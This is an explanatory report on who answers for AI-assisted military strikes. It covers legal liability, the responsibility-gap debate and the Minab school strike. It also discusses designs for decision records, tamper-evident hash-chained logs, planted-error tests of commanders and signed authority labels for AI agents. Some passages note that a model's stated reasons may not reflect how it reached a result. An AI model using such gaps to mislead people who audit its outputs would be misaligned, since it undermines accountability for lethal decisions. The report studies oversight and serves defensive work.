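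An unsuitable system may also be the fault of the officials who bought or approved it. Roff (2022) argues that if an approved AI weapon commits violations that were objectively foreseeable, acquisition officials, not the commander, should face criminal liability. She also wants armies to train officers widely on when such systems are safe to use. Otherwise, an officer's peers have no basis for judging what a reasonable commander would have done, so the "should have known" standard has little meaning.

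### The developer

A developer might be liable as an accessory. The Rome Statute requires an accessory to act for the purpose of facilitating the crime, which excludes nearly any company trying to build an accurate product. The Yugoslav tribunal required only that the accessory know the help would assist a crime, but someone else still had to commit the crime.

Victims would also find it hard to sue a developer in the United States. In *Boyle v. United Technologies* (1988), the Supreme Court protected military contractors from claims over defective designs if the government had approved reasonably precise specifications, the equipment met them, and the contractor had warned the government of any dangers that only the contractor knew about. A developer may therefore be most open to liability when it knew of a danger and did not tell the government.

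Palantir's denial of responsibility for the data behind the Minab strike has some support. Two people familiar with the company's contracts said, in an investigation published by the Los Angeles Times, that the government has primary responsibility for the quality of that data. But they added that users of such tools often come to expect things of them that are not in the contract. A developer that learned officers were relying on a check its software did not perform, and kept quiet, would have a much weaker case for denying responsibility.

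### The state

A state is responsible for everything its armed forces do, under Article 91 of Additional Protocol I and the general law of state responsibility. A claimant must prove that the conduct was attributable to the state and broke an international obligation, but usually doesn't have to identify a guilty individual. Software makes little difference to attribution, because the people who deployed it and acted on its output belong to the state's forces.

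The law is less clear on whether a reasonable mistake excuses the state. According to Just Security's *When Intelligence Fails*, the target must actually be a military objective, but the United States considers the duty met if its forces acted on a reasonable, good-faith belief that it was. Even on that view, a state can't rely on a belief its forces formed without making obvious checks.

A state that breaks the law owes full reparation, which Kumar says includes compensation and rehabilitation, and must prosecute any war crimes its forces committed. The United States has usually made ex gratia payments, which admit no wrongdoing. Crootof (2016), in *War torts*, argues that autonomous weapons will inevitably commit serious violations that nobody intended or recklessly caused, and that no individual should face criminal punishment for these. She would instead hold the state liable and make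 it pay, as a company pays for an accident. This would help victims if they could find a court with jurisdiction over the state. It would give the officers involved little reason to behave differently unless the state passed on some of the cost or blame to them.

### The responsibility-gap argument

Crootof's position assumes that sometimes no individual deserves blame. The philosopher Andreas Matthias defended this idea in his 2004 article "The responsibility gap". He argued that we hold people responsible for a machine because they can know and control what it does. A machine that learns can change its behaviour after it leaves the factory, in ways that neither the maker nor the operator can predict. The less control they have, the less justified we are in blaming them, and nobody else becomes responsible instead.

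In "Killer Robots" (2007), Robert Sparrow applied the argument to autonomous weapons. He argued that no one could be held responsible for what such a weapon chose to do. The programmers may have warned that it would sometimes make mistakes, and they don't control its choices once it has learned from experience. The commander ordered its use but can't fairly answer for choices she could neither predict nor control. The weapon can't be punished in any meaningful sense. Sparrow believed that war can be fought justly only if someone can answer for the deaths in it, so he concluded that using such weapons would be unethical.

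With decision support, a person approves every strike, and how far that escapes this argument depends on how much control the approval gives them. Small Wars Journal warns that a person who has only seconds to veto a machine's decision becomes "a mere procedural cog". Simpson's operator, who holds down a button while her ship engages 1,000 targets, has little more control than Sparrow's commander.

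Madeleine Clare Elish, an anthropologist who studies technology, noticed that institutions usually find someone to blame anyway. In a 2019 paper, she described the "moral crumple zone". A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside. In an automated system, she argued, the nearest human operator may absorb the blame and so protect the technology's reputation. Her examples include the 1979 Three Mile Island nuclear accident and the 2009 crash of Air France Flight 447. In both, public accounts focused on the operators' errors, although the operators had been struggling with confusing information from automated systems.

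### The replies

In *Command Accountability for AI Weapon Systems in the Law of Armed Conflict* (2021), announced in International Law Reporter, James Kraska of the U.S. Naval War College responds to the concern about an accountability gap by arguing that command accountability already covers AI weapons. In his view, a commander is directly and individually accountable for how she selects, oversees and employs these weapons, whatever they do afterwards. Her superiors can discipline her, a court-martial can try her, and political leaders can end her career. Buchan and Tsagourias (2020) make the related point that people still program and deploy autonomous cyber weapons.

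Filler, in *Responsibility in Machine-Age Warfare*, goes further and says that any gap in responsibility comes from an institution's deliberate or negligent choices, not from the technology. He compares the commander to a ship's captain who is asleep during a negligent collision. The Navy may relieve her of command although she was not on the bridge, because her job was to build a crew that could sail safely without her. Similarly, a commander who defines which targets a system may engage remains responsible after delegating the execution to it.

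Kraska and Filler show that an army can always make somebody answer, but that doesn't settle Sparrow's question of whether the person deserves it. A navy can relieve a captain after a collision because it has lost confidence in her, but a criminal court needs proof of her own guilt. If a commander had no real control over the system, holding her accountable makes her what Elish calls a "moral crumple zone", a person who takes the blame for a failure she could not control. Kraska's argument is most convincing when the commander chose the system, or chose to use it where she knew it worked badly.

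Kevin Jon Heller, an international lawyer, doubts that machines create a special problem. He compares the mistakes of autonomous weapons with those of people, according to *Countering the Humans vs AWS Narrative and the Inevitable Accountability Gaps* (2025), which disputes his view. After the Belgrade embassy bombing, the CIA dismissed one officer and reprimanded six others, but nobody stood trial. Honest human error leaves a gap in criminal liability too. AI may widen it by increasing the number of strikes that rest on honest but unchecked beliefs.

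### The commander who hides and the commander who takes the blame

Filler worries most about leaders who use a machine to avoid feeling responsible. Layers of calculation, confidence scores and procedural checks can act as a "moral car wash" that makes violence seem technically authorised instead of personally chosen. Senior leaders may say they knew too little about the system to control it, while the blame falls on junior staff. If the Israeli officers' account is right, describing the Lavender strikes as machine decisions would excuse the superiors who adopted the list and leave the blame with the junior officers who approved each name.

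An article in The Cove, the Australian Army's professional development site, describes the opposite injustice. At 02:47, a commander receives a recommendation to strike, with a confidence score of 0.94. An allied force supplied the model, and allied analysts the commander has never met spent 16 hours studying the target. The commander has 90 seconds to authorise the strike, and the legal officer has 30 seconds to advise. The commander has to ask whether the allied force's standard or Australia's applies. In this story the strike goes well, but if it had killed a family, the commander would have had to answer for advice that nobody in the headquarters could fully check. The article notes that Australia has not yet published the standard for judging such a commander.

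How far a short deadline excuses a commander depends on why it was short. If a launcher appears without warning and is about to fire, a colonel may have no way to get more than 90 seconds to decide. Another colonel may have only 90 seconds because she promised her superiors 1,000 strikes in a day. She had weeks to foresee that she couldn't examine them, so she bears more of the blame for an unchecked mistake, and so do the superiors who accepted or demanded that number. An inquiry that looked only at the last 90 seconds would miss this difference.

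Lieutenant General Vipul Shinghal, deputy chief of India's army staff, described the pressure on such commanders in a speech reported by The New Indian Express. If a commander does not act on the AI's recommendation, he may lose the opportunity and have to explain himself later. If he acts and the strike goes wrong, the system gives him no "moral buffer", because he remains morally responsible for the lives at stake.

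Shinghal illustrated the value of refusing with a scenario that also appears in Digital Watch's *Building Trusted AI at Scale Cities Startups & Digital Sovereignty* (2026), a summary of his February keynote. Sensors detect movement where only enemy troops should be, and the system recommends a strike. The commander asks what the system doesn't know and decides not to strike. The people turn out to be civilians leaving the area.

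The law treats these two risks differently. Under Additional Protocol I, a person whose status is in doubt counts as a civilian, so a commander who refuses because of genuine doubt has complied with the law even if the target later proves to be hostile. Her army may still hold the refusal against her. If the launcher she spared kills ten soldiers, everyone will know that the software recommended a strike and that she refused. If she approves a strike on a family, outsiders may never learn who they were, and she can say she followed a system with a good record. An army that wants commanders to use their own judgement would have to assess both choices by what they knew at the time and protect those who refuse for good reasons.

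Not every refusal to use an AI system can be protected, because refusing can also get people killed. Filler argues that a commander who rejects a more precise AI system for a familiar but less discriminating human process may accept avoidable deaths to keep her conscience clear. This argument depends on evidence that the system is more precise in the conditions she faces, which commanders seldom have.

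### The law applied to the strike in Minab

Published analyses of the Minab strike largely agree that the United States broke the law of war. Just Security finds reliance on such an outdated record hard to reconcile with the duty to do everything feasible to verify a target. If planners programmed all the missiles in advance and nobody reassessed after the first hit, that would raise a separate question about precautions.

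The analyses disagree about whether anyone committed a war crime. According to Just Security, a conviction under the Rome Statute is unlikely because nobody in the chain appears to have known that the building was a school. Bo, of the Asser Institute, finds a conviction more plausible. She argues that a gross failure to verify can itself be evidence of intent or recklessness, and that the danger here was so obvious that the people choosing the target must at least have accepted it. Kumar also considers a war crime possible if investigators find recklessness, and reports that more than 100 American experts in international law took the same position in April.

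The UN fact-finding mission has since decided that the evidence meets that standard. According to The Straits Times' *UN mission finds grounds to believe US committed war crimes in Iran*, the mission concluded that the United States knew of a substantial risk of hitting a civilian object and acted recklessly. The mission can't convict anyone, and a finding about a government doesn't establish what a particular officer knew.

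None of the three legal analyses considers CNN's later report that senior commanders set aside alerts about outdated records. If the report is true, the case that those commanders were reckless is stronger, because they had been alerted to a risk. They might reply that the alerts were about old data in general, not a school in Minab. Hundreds of old records could still be accurate, so a court would need to know how many alerts there were, what they contained and how long checking them would have taken.

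The staff who had expected Maven to flag stale intelligence might be able to cite their reliance on AI as a defence to a war crime charge. Recklessness requires awareness of a risk, and a person who trusts a machine to catch errors may never become aware of it. The same automation bias could, however, be strong evidence of negligence.

Command responsibility probably adds little, because the prosecutor would still have to prove that someone under the officer's command had committed a crime, which leads back to the question of intent. Under Article 28, "should have known" is enough for military commanders, and an officer who had received the alerts might well meet that standard. Just Security writes that a commander must have known of the violation or consciously disregarded information that clearly indicated it, but Article 28 applies that test to civilian superiors.

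Just Security considers dereliction of duty the most realistic charge. It could apply to an officer who neglected a duty to keep the record current or verify the target, but only if investigators could trace the failure to that person. The offence does not cover civilians, and the Defense Intelligence Agency employs many. Pursuing whoever last handled the record could create a moral crumple zone, where that person takes the blame even though senior officials had cut the civilian-harm team and demanded the rapid campaign. The analyst who recorded the changes in 2019 seems to have done more than most.

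American precedent suggests few people will face punishment. After a U.S. aircraft struck a Doctors Without Borders hospital in Kunduz, Afghanistan, in 2015, the military found that some personnel had broken the rules of engagement and the law of armed conflict. It imposed only minor discipline and, as Kumar recounts, said the term "war crimes" is typically reserved for intentional acts.

The United States also has a duty to investigate credible allegations of war crimes. In October, The Straits Times' *Pentagon plans to hold report on Iran school strike past November midterms* reported that senior officials intended to withhold the Minab findings until after the congressional elections at the earliest. A House defence bill would require the Pentagon to give the armed services committee the final report within 30 days of completing it, but the Pentagon could delay that deadline by not declaring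 the report complete.

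## What records would show afterwards who decided?

An officer who approved 80 strikes in one night may not remember what she saw before approving the 43rd. A prosecutor, an investigator or her superior would then depend on the decision record, a stored account of what the system proposed, what the person saw and did, and when.

Brandes (2026) says in *Record Sufficiency* that organisations usually keep the evidence for a decision and its result, but often lose the step between them. Brandes, an independent researcher whose examples are civilian, considers a record sufficient if it is true and someone with only the record and the items it cites can explain the decision, see its limits, work through it again and challenge it. A headquarters that kept the drone video and the fire order, but not the screen the colonel approved, couldn't explain her decision.

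### What to write down

The record should list each input with the date someone collected the information and the date someone last checked it. Otherwise, a system that copied a ten-year-old entry yesterday might date it yesterday. In the Minab case, these dates and a copy of the screen would show whether the approving officer could see how old the school's entry was.

The record should also identify each program's version, its settings and the instructions people gave it, so that an investigator can run the same search again. A language model may answer the same request differently each time, so the system has to save the original output too. *Preserving Decision Sovereignty in Military AI* (Wei and Shu, 2026) proposes a military audit layer that would log all of this, along with the rules that the case triggered, any human interventions and the outcome. Wei and Shu warn that an army relying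 on a supplier's documentation may be unable to work out why a model withheld or altered an output, so they want the state to control the logs. Their design is conceptual, and they report no trial of it.

Rejected options belong in the record as well. *Brain API* (2026), which describes a control system for AI agents, compares a full decision record with the log of an ordinary gatekeeping program that admits or rejects requests. An auditor could answer all six of the paper's test questions from the full record, but only two from the log. The people who designed the record also chose the questions, so its perfect score isn't surprising. The log's failure is more informative because a gatekeeper receives one request at a time and so has no alternatives to record. A commander who receives a single draft is in much the same position.

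Because the system may hold information that the commander never saw, the record has to reproduce her screen and show what she opened and for how long. *ANASSA* (2026), a design for AI agents that work with spatial data, has an approval record that includes the evidence the person viewed, any changes they made and the exact version of the plan they authorised. The exact version is needed because software might revise the plan after the commander approves it but before it is released.

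An approval also needs the right authority behind it. *Auditable Claims about AI Agents* (Zhao, 2026) gives the invented example of a firm that says a person approves every email its AI agent sends outside the company. The agent's log shows that a user clicked to confirm one email, but the server that issues permissions has no grant covering that recipient and attachment. The email was therefore unauthorised under the firm's own policy, even though the click was genuine. In a headquarters, the equivalent grant could name the target, the weapon and a time limit, so that nobody could use an approval for one target to strike another.

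The record should contain the order exactly as the unit received it, because a data link may drop everything except the location, munition and time.

### A sample record

This invented record covers the river-crossing strike described earlier, with some details added.

| Field | Entry | What an investigator could learn |
|---|---|---|
| Inputs and their age | Radio intercept, 22 minutes. Satellite image, 31 hours. Social media posts, 3 hours. Drone video, live. Map of buildings, last check 14 months ago | Whether the evidence was current |
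| Software | Versions of the search, ranking and drafting programs. Engineers set the search threshold five months earlier | Whether a rerun gives the same result, and who chose the settings |
| Proposal | Strike the shed with rockets | What the software put forward |
| Rivals | Aircraft with a small bomb, first in the ranking until the analyst asked for weapons in range at 02:13. 39 other objects on the list. 2,960 below the threshold | Which alternatives existed, and who or what removed them |
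| Colonel's screen | Draft order, map and estimate of civilian harm. She did not open the drone video or the earlier ranking | What she could have known |
| Time open | 02:14:06 to 02:15:02 (56 seconds) | How long she had to examine the draft |
| Changes | Analyst: only weapons in range. Colonel: none | What people contributed |
| Stated reason | Colonel, aloud, at 02:14:58: "It threatens the bridges and it's about to leave." | Why she said she approved |
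| Authority | For the strike, her command of the battery. For moving the drone, her standing authorisation from a week earlier | Whose legal power lay behind each step |
| Order sent | Location, munition, time and her name. The battery received it at 02:15:09 | What the crew knew |

With this record, an investigator could settle most of the five tests of authorship. For the choice test, for example, they would learn that the colonel never opened the ranking that would have shown her the aircraft. The difference test is harder, because the investigator could rerun the software without the analyst's request to see what it would have proposed, but could not establish what the colonel would then have decided.

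The record also doesn't show what she was thinking. During those 56 seconds she may have studied the harm estimate, or she may have been listening to the radio. Zhao includes what an approver understood among the things that even complete records can't establish. Her stated reason helps a little because it mentions that this launcher was about to leave, whereas "valid military target" would have fit every draft she saw that night.

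It also matters when the colonel gave her reason. American courts judge a government agency's decision by the grounds the agency gave at the time, and they are suspicious of reasons it gives later. Brandes applies this to decision records, because a reader can't tell an accurate reason written afterwards from a rationalisation. The colonel could still add a fuller account in the morning, but the system should store it as a separate entry with its own timestamp.

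### The machine's reasons

Software can give a reason too, such as "vehicle tracks and radio signals typical of a launcher", but that reason is itself an output and may not describe how the program reached its result. A language model can write a plausible justification for a recommendation that depended on something else in the data. Solozobov (2026), in *Decision Trace Schema for Governance Evidence in Real-Time Risk Systems*, proposes a standard format for recording automated decisions. He acknowledges that for a system that relies purely on machine learning, the format captures who authorised the output and under what conditions, but not the model's internal reasoning.

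An investigator with the saved inputs and the same version of the software can test the explanation, for example by removing the vehicle tracks from the data and running the program again. If the shed scores just as high, the tracks probably made little difference, even though the explanation cited them. The test takes a lot of work when several inputs carry the same information, because removing any one of them may change nothing.

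### Tracing a proposal to its sources

The World Wide Web Consortium (W3C), which sets technical standards for the web, published *PROV-DM* (2013), a general standard for describing where information came from. It has three basic elements. An entity is a thing, such as an image or a report. An activity uses or produces entities. An agent is a person, organisation or program that bears some responsibility for what happened.

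People can follow the links between these elements backwards. In the earlier example, two sources seemed to identify a truck as a launcher. The links would lead from the officer's report back to the first program's detection, so the sources would no longer look independent.

*PROV-AGENT* (Souza, Gueroudji and colleagues, 2025) extends the standard to cover the prompts, model calls and decisions of AI agents. The researchers applied it to a metal 3D-printing project at Oak Ridge National Laboratory, where an agent chooses the settings for each layer based partly on its earlier choices, so one mistake can spread through the whole part. The recorded links let users trace a bad result back to the prompt and data behind it, or forward to the steps it affected. Agents that pass tasks to one another in a headquarters would create similar chains of decisions.

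But a link may not show what influenced a decision. W3C gives the example of an artist who mixes some paint and never puts it on the canvas. Similarly, an analyst may open a report and then nominate a target without relying on the report. The standard can also be used to record that a program acted on someone's behalf. Its definition of delegation leaves that person with some of the responsibility, but a relationship recorded in a database doesn't settle who is legally answerable.

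Solozobov describes a message format for battle-management systems in which each message identifies the earlier messages it came from. The format works only if every algorithm uses the same message network, and the links are lost wherever information moves outside it. If an officer reads out a target's location over the telephone, for example, the next system receives the location without its history. The links also cover only information that somebody used. The analyst's 2019 note about the school in Minab apparently never reached the target database, so tracing the target's history would not have led to it.

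### Making later changes visible

After a bad strike, someone with access to the database might alter the record. Engineers make such changes detectable with a hash, a short code computed from a piece of data. Changing a single character produces a different code. In *aiAuthZ* (2026), a system for controlling what AI agents may do, each record's hash also covers the hash of the record before it:

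Hash of record 57 = SHA-256(hash of record 56, the number 57, contents of record 57)

SHA-256 is a widely used hash function. If someone changes the colonel's 56 seconds in record 57 to 156, the record's contents no longer match its hash. If they compute a new hash, it won't match the old one stored in record 58, so they have to change that record too, and then every record after it.

Someone with full control of the database could do that. The only protection is a copy of the latest hash that they can't alter. If a headquarters sent one to an outside inspector every hour, anyone controlling the database could rewrite at most the last hour of records undetected. *A Black Box for Agentic Processes* (2026) points out that people who rely on a log held entirely by its operator still have to trust the operator.

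A chain can also be intact but incomplete. *Agent Flight Recorder* (2026), a design for a tamper-evident log of what AI agents do, protects the events it records but doesn't guarantee that every event reaches the recorder. Zhao recommends comparing such a log with one that somebody else keeps. For strikes, the second log could be the artillery battery's own list of the orders it received. Any order that appears in only the battery's list or only the headquarters' chain needs an explanation. Neither this comparison nor the hash check would catch an officer who entered a false reason at the time, since hashing preserves false entries as well as true ones.

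### When communications fail

Jamming may cut off a command post for days, so its records can't depend on a distant server. The post could keep its own chain and save each record on two local drives before releasing the order. *The Acknowledgment Point Is the System* (2026) studies this step in civilian AI systems by measuring what happens to a recorded decision between its confirmation and its recovery after a failure. If the system confirms a decision before saving it, a power cut can leave an order with no record.

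A SHA-256 hash takes up only 32 bytes, so the post could send it with the order over a weak radio link and deliver the full record when the connection returns. Headquarters could check that nobody had changed the record in the meantime. If a shell destroyed both drives before the full record was sent, the hash would prove that a record had existed but reveal nothing about its contents.

The enemy might also capture the computer. *NovaFabric* (2026), another design for recording what agents do, credits Bruce Schneier and John Kelsey with a method that prevents an intruder from secretly altering entries made before the break-in. The system keeps replacing the secret key that protects new entries and destroys each old key, so a captured machine no longer holds the keys that protected its earlier entries. Solozobov notes that the captor could still delete entries or add false ones after the capture.

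### Proposals for military logs

*Losing the Loop* (Annett and Giordano, 2026) describes a model of command called SYNTHComm. It requires "auditable decision logs", outputs that users can understand, and human approval when escalation crosses a set threshold. The human role depends on how autonomous the software is. When software only gathers information and makes recommendations, a person checks its outputs. At the highest of the paper's five levels of autonomy, people exercise judgment mainly beforehand, through design, testing and doctrine.

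Annett and Giordano do not list what the logs should contain. At their highest level, a log of individual approvals would be nearly empty. A more useful log would record who set the system's limits, which test results they had seen and which situations they had considered. It could show the difference between the two commanders in the earlier example, who signed identical permissions although only one had thought about the clinic.

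Annett and Giordano also worry that AI removes the friction that once made officers pause. The Cove suggests a procedure that would restore some of it. An operator would state the recommendation, its confidence score, the model and the data source aloud, and the commander would acknowledge each by name before authorising the strike. If the data were doubtful or the model had recently changed, the strike would be flagged for extra documentation and possibly a review, but it could still go ahead. The legal officer would work through five questions, ending with what the commander would ask if they had ten more seconds. These are drafts for units to try, and there are no results yet. A recording of the spoken exchange would be better evidence of who decided than a click, although people can recite a checklist without thinking.

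### Writing for the record

People behave differently when they know somebody will check their records. *Accountability Capture* (Chappidi, Cobbe and colleagues, 2025) surveyed 100 people who work with algorithmic systems in civilian organisations. Half reported that record-keeping had changed their organisation for the better, and some described colleagues becoming more careful. But 23 said employees had tried to resist or evade record-keeping. One described people changing large amounts of data to meet their performance targets, then changing it back after the audit. This was a small online survey, so the proportions may differ in an army.

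An officer who expects investigators to check viewing times can leave a draft open for two minutes while she does something else, and if she has to give a reason, she can paste in a stock phrase. Brandes found something similar in 25 statements that online platforms had filed in a European Union database to explain why they had restricted content or accounts. Eighteen of them had no free text explaining why the particular item fell under the rule.

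Automatic checks may not help much. Brandes also put one defect in each of 164 copies of sample records and ran them through a basic format check. The check rejected all 51 copies that lacked a required section and accepted the other 113, including copies with blank answers or contradictory entries. Stricter checks can find blanks and contradictions, but a person has to judge whether "valid military target" is a real reason.

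### Too many records, and records that stay secret

There may be too many strikes to review every record. ABC 17 News quotes General Michael Kurilla, a former head of Central Command, as saying that the command built a system able to handle more than a thousand targets every 24 hours. If a reviewer needed 30 minutes for each record, a thousand would take 500 hours, or a day's work for about 63 people. A random sample of 50 would take only 25 hours, but if ten of the thousand strikes were mistakes, the sample would have about a 40% chance of including any of them.

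Solozobov suggests keeping brief records of all decisions, more detail on those that cross a threshold, and full records of the most serious ones. Most strikes would belong in the last group, so an army would probably save everything and decide what to read first. It could begin with cases involving reported civilian harm, old inputs, very short viewing times or late changes to the options. It would also need to review a random sample, because officers would learn what attracts attention. That sample should include objects the software filtered out, or the reviewers, like the commander, would see only what the software had selected.

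Military reviewers may also see records that courts and victims' families never will. Human Rights Watch's *Addressing Artificial Intelligence in the Military Domain* (2026) calls on states to be open immediately about the role of AI in their use of force. Hashing can ease part of the conflict between openness and secrecy. *aiAuthZ* lets an operator erase the contents of old records without breaking the chain, because the hashes cover a fingerprint of the contents, not the contents themselves. An army could use the same principle to black out an intelligence source and still let a judge confirm that nobody had altered the rest. The age of the inputs and the time the draft was open are probably less sensitive than the source, and they might be enough to show whether anyone had a real chance to check the draft. But the judge needs to receive the record first, and the Pentagon still hasn't released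 its findings on Minab.

### Two commanders with the same approval rate

How often a commander overrules the software doesn't show whether she examined its proposals, so an army can't use that count in place of reading the records. Suppose two commanders each receive 400 proposals, four of which are wrong. The careful commander examines every proposal, refuses the four wrong ones and approves the other 396. The careless one also approves 396, but she picks her four refusals at random, so there is a 96% chance that she approves all four wrong proposals.

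Reviewers could tell the commanders apart if they knew which proposals were wrong, but in war they may never find out. *Just AI Governance and the Forbidden-Boundary Principle* (2026) recommends looking at the reasons for refusals and the time people spent, and also reviewing individual cases in detail, because a high rate of corrections doesn't necessarily mean good oversight.

In an exercise, the organisers know the right answers because they plant the errors. Suppose they give each of two commanders 200 proposals and make 20 of them wrong, for instance by using an outdated image or putting a clinic next to the target. One commander catches 18 of the errors and the other catches 2. If the two were equally good at spotting errors, chance would produce a gap this wide less than once in a million exercises.

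The organisers also have to count how many sound proposals each commander refuses, since someone who refused everything would catch all 20 errors. *Beyond Accuracy* (2026), a study of language models that check recommendations, uses a standard measure called sensitivity, or d′, which separates the ability to recognise errors from a general readiness to refuse:

d′ = z(share of wrong proposals refused) − z(share of sound proposals refused)

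Here z converts each share into a position on a bell curve, measured in standard deviations. Someone who refuses wrong and sound proposals equally often scores zero. If the careful commander also refuses 9 of the 180 sound proposals and the careless one refuses 18, the results are:

| Commander | Wrong proposals refused | Sound proposals refused | Total approved | d′ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Careful | 18 of 20 | 9 of 180 | 173 of 200 | 2.9 |
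| Careless | 2 of 20 | 18 of 180 | 180 of 200 | 0 |

Their approval rates are still close, at 86.5% and 90%, but only one of them can tell a good proposal from a bad one.

### What airports have learned from planted errors

Airports have used a similar method for years. Their X-ray systems occasionally insert an image of a weapon or bomb into a picture of a real bag and record whether the screener notices. *Reliability and validity of threat image projection data* (Buser, Schwaninger and colleagues, 2025) analysed about 1.2 million of these tests, taken by 728 screeners at a European airport over four years. Screeners who caught more of the inserted images were more likely to catch real prohibited items that testers tried to smuggle through. Planted errors can predict performance on the real task, at least in baggage screening.

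The study also shows that judging one person fairly takes many tests. About 100 images per screener gave a reliability of 0.7, meaning that 70% of the variation in scores reflected real differences between people and the rest was noise. The formula that Buser and colleagues used gives a reliability of only about 0.32 for 20 images. Twenty planted errors can distinguish a commander who catches 18 from one who catches 2, but an army shouldn't use them to promote someone who caught 14 over someone who caught 12. Buser and colleagues cite an ideal reliability above 0.9 for decisions that affect a person's career, which would take nearly 400 images.

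People also tend to miss rare targets more often than common ones. An exercise in which one proposal in ten is wrong might therefore make commanders look more alert than they would be in a war where one in a hundred is wrong. The airport inserted images into 2.9% of bags. At that rate, planting 20 errors would take about 690 proposals.

An airport can plant test images during ordinary work because the system tells the screener about the test at once. A headquarters couldn't safely do this during live operations, since a fake target might reach a real battery. It would have to use exercises, where officers may take extra care. Even a high score in those exercises wouldn't show what the colonel did in her 56 seconds.

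The exercise should measure what commanders do about an error, as well as whether they notice it. In *EduPanel* (2026), experts checked an AI system's ratings of teaching videos, and some of the ratings contained planted errors. The experts disagreed with 44% of the errors and 10% of the correct ratings, but they changed their own ratings in only 21% of the cases with a planted error, compared with 17% without one. A commander who notes a doubt about the shed but approves the order anyway will leave a better record than one who noticed nothing, but the rockets will be fired in both cases.

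## Can an order be marked to show whose authority it carries?

An authority marking is a label or signature attached to an order that shows who issued it, by what authority, and what part a machine played. A battery crew may have only minutes to act on an order, and the marking would immediately give them some of the information that an investigator can spend months studying in a decision record. Armed forces have long marked orders with the issuer and the authority, so only the machine's part would be new.

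### Signatures, codes and data labels

A signature block gives the issuer's name, rank and position. Headquarters also limit who may release a message, so some officers can draft an order but not send it. Neither practice helps much if an enemy copies the signature block. The recipient also needs authentication, meaning proof that the message came from its stated sender and that nobody has changed it.

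An American president ordering a nuclear launch first identifies himself to the Pentagon with codes unique to him, reportedly printed on a card called the "biscuit", and then transmits the order, according to the Congressional Research Service. The chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff would help to authenticate it, but General Mark Milley, when he held that post, said he was part of the "chain of communication", not the "chain of command". The president does not need anyone else's agreement. Some analysts think he would have less than ten minutes to decide if missiles were already on their way, so an authenticated order could still be hasty.

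Launch crews also check the order. According to Knowledge (XXG), an online encyclopedia, both officers compare the code in the order with one in a sealed envelope, which they keep in a safe with two locks, and must agree that the order is valid. This two-person rule makes it hard for one officer to invent or misread an order, but their role does not include judging whether the attack is wise. War on the Rocks describes another barrier, the permissive action link, a code that someone must enter before the warhead will arm. *Nuclear command and control*, an encyclopedia article, describes an American law requiring that AI not undermine the authentication of command communications.

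NATO's STANAG 4774 sets the format of a confidentiality label for data, which gives the classification and any further restrictions on who may see the data. STANAG 4778 covers how to bind the label to the data so that nobody can separate or alter them unnoticed. NATO's *Metadata Binding Mechanism* (2017), which contains the binding standard, aims to make allies do this consistently throughout the information's life. NATO's catalogue of security products includes the SDoT Labelling Service 2, which creates and checks such labels. Its maker, INFODAS, says that even the smallest change to the data invalidates the label and stops the data from leaving a classified network.

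These labels control who may read something. As the software company Isode (2026) explains, a system checks the label against the reader's security clearance. An order could therefore carry a valid confidentiality label even if its sender had no authority to give it. But the same binding technique works for other kinds of information, and NATO could use it to attach an authority marking.

### Four possible labels

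The scheme below is an illustration, not an existing military standard. It uses the river-crossing example, with some orders added.

| Label | What it means | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Written and decided by a person | A person chose what to do and wrote the order | The colonel tells a battery in her own words to cover the far bank |
| Drafted by machine, decided by a person | A person chose the target and method, and software wrote the text | The colonel decides to hit a known launcher from the air, and a language model writes the order |
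| Proposed by machine, approved by a person | Software put forward the target or method, and a person accepted it | The rocket strike on the farm shed |
| Issued by machine under a standing authorisation | Software chose the action and sent the order within limits a person had set | An agent tells a drone crew to watch the shed |

"Drafted" and "proposed" would be the hardest to tell apart. A workable rule might count an order as proposed if software supplied a target, method or time that no person had already specified. The strike on the shed would then count as proposed, even though the analyst made some of the choices. Separate labels for the target, the method and the wording would be more accurate, but a crew with a minute to act would probably ignore them.

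Even an order labeled "written and decided by a person" could still reflect machine influence, since the colonel might have picked the target from a list the software had filtered.

All four kinds of order can bind the crew, so the label would mainly help them decide what to check. A drone crew with a machine-issued order should check that the order falls within the colonel's limits. A unit that can see the shed might report washing on the line more readily if it knew that software had proposed the strike and the colonel had seen only a draft.

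### Signing the order and the label together

Digital signatures are an established technology. The signer uses a private key that only they should hold, and anyone can check the signature with the matching public key. The procedure below shows how an army could use a digital signature to protect the label as well as the order.

1. The headquarters' software assembles a message, M, in a fixed format. It contains the order, its label, the authority relied on, the recipient, a serial number, the time of issue and an expiry time.
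2. The colonel reads M on her screen, inserts a card that holds her private key and enters her PIN.
3. The card signs a hash of the whole message: s = Sign(private key, SHA-256(M)).
4. The headquarters sends M and s to the battery, with a certificate from the army confirming that the matching public key belongs to the colonel.
5. The battery's computer calculates the hash of the message it received and uses the public key to check it against s. It also checks the certificate, the expiry time, the serial number and its list of current commands and delegations.

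Suppose the colonel signs at 02:15:02 and the order expires at 02:35. If someone moves the target by 100 metres, or changes the label from "proposed by machine" to "written and decided by a person", the hash changes and the check fails. If the enemy records the order and sends it again at dawn, the crew can tell because the order has expired and its serial number has already been used. The expiry time also protects the crew from acting on a real order that arrives too late, after the launcher has gone.

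The authority field needs a separate check, because a genuine officer can sign an order she has no power to give. For the strike, the field would refer to the colonel's command of the battery. For the drone, it would refer to her standing authorisation from the week before, and the crew's computer would check that the order falls within the area and dates it sets.

In *Provable Authority*, Blackburn, Hines and colleagues (2026), who work for a company called ChainIT, propose similar checks for payments. The paper describes the design but no trial of it. They want to prevent, for example, a failure in which two people approve a payment on a screen but the system then sends a file with different details. They would tie each approval to a hash of the exact transaction, much as the colonel's signature covers the exact order.

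Blackburn and colleagues also describe how two payment requests can together overspend a budget if they arrive at the same moment and each is checked against the same remaining money. To prevent this, their system reserves part of the budget before it lets either request proceed. Similarly, if a standing authorisation allows ten strikes and nine have taken place, two agents might each conclude that they may order the tenth. A headquarters could reserve strikes in the same way.

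### Credentials for AI agents

An agent that sends orders under a standing authorisation can't use the colonel's card, so it needs its own credential, a signed digital document that shows what it may do and on whose behalf. Researchers have published many designs for such credentials since 2025, nearly all for civilian software.

*Identity Management for Agentic AI* (2025) notes that agents now often impersonate their users, so an outside service can't tell whether it is dealing with a person or a program. It recommends credentials that identify both the user who delegated the authority and the agent using it. Subordinates follow the same principle in military correspondence when they sign "by direction of" a commander.

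*Authenticated Delegation and Authorized AI Agents* (South, Marro and colleagues, 2025) proposes three linked documents. The first identifies the user. The second identifies the agent and can list its abilities and limitations. The user signs the third, a delegation that refers to the other two, states what the agent may do, and includes an expiry time or a way to revoke it. The colonel's delegation might let one agent direct four drones inside a marked area until noon on Friday.

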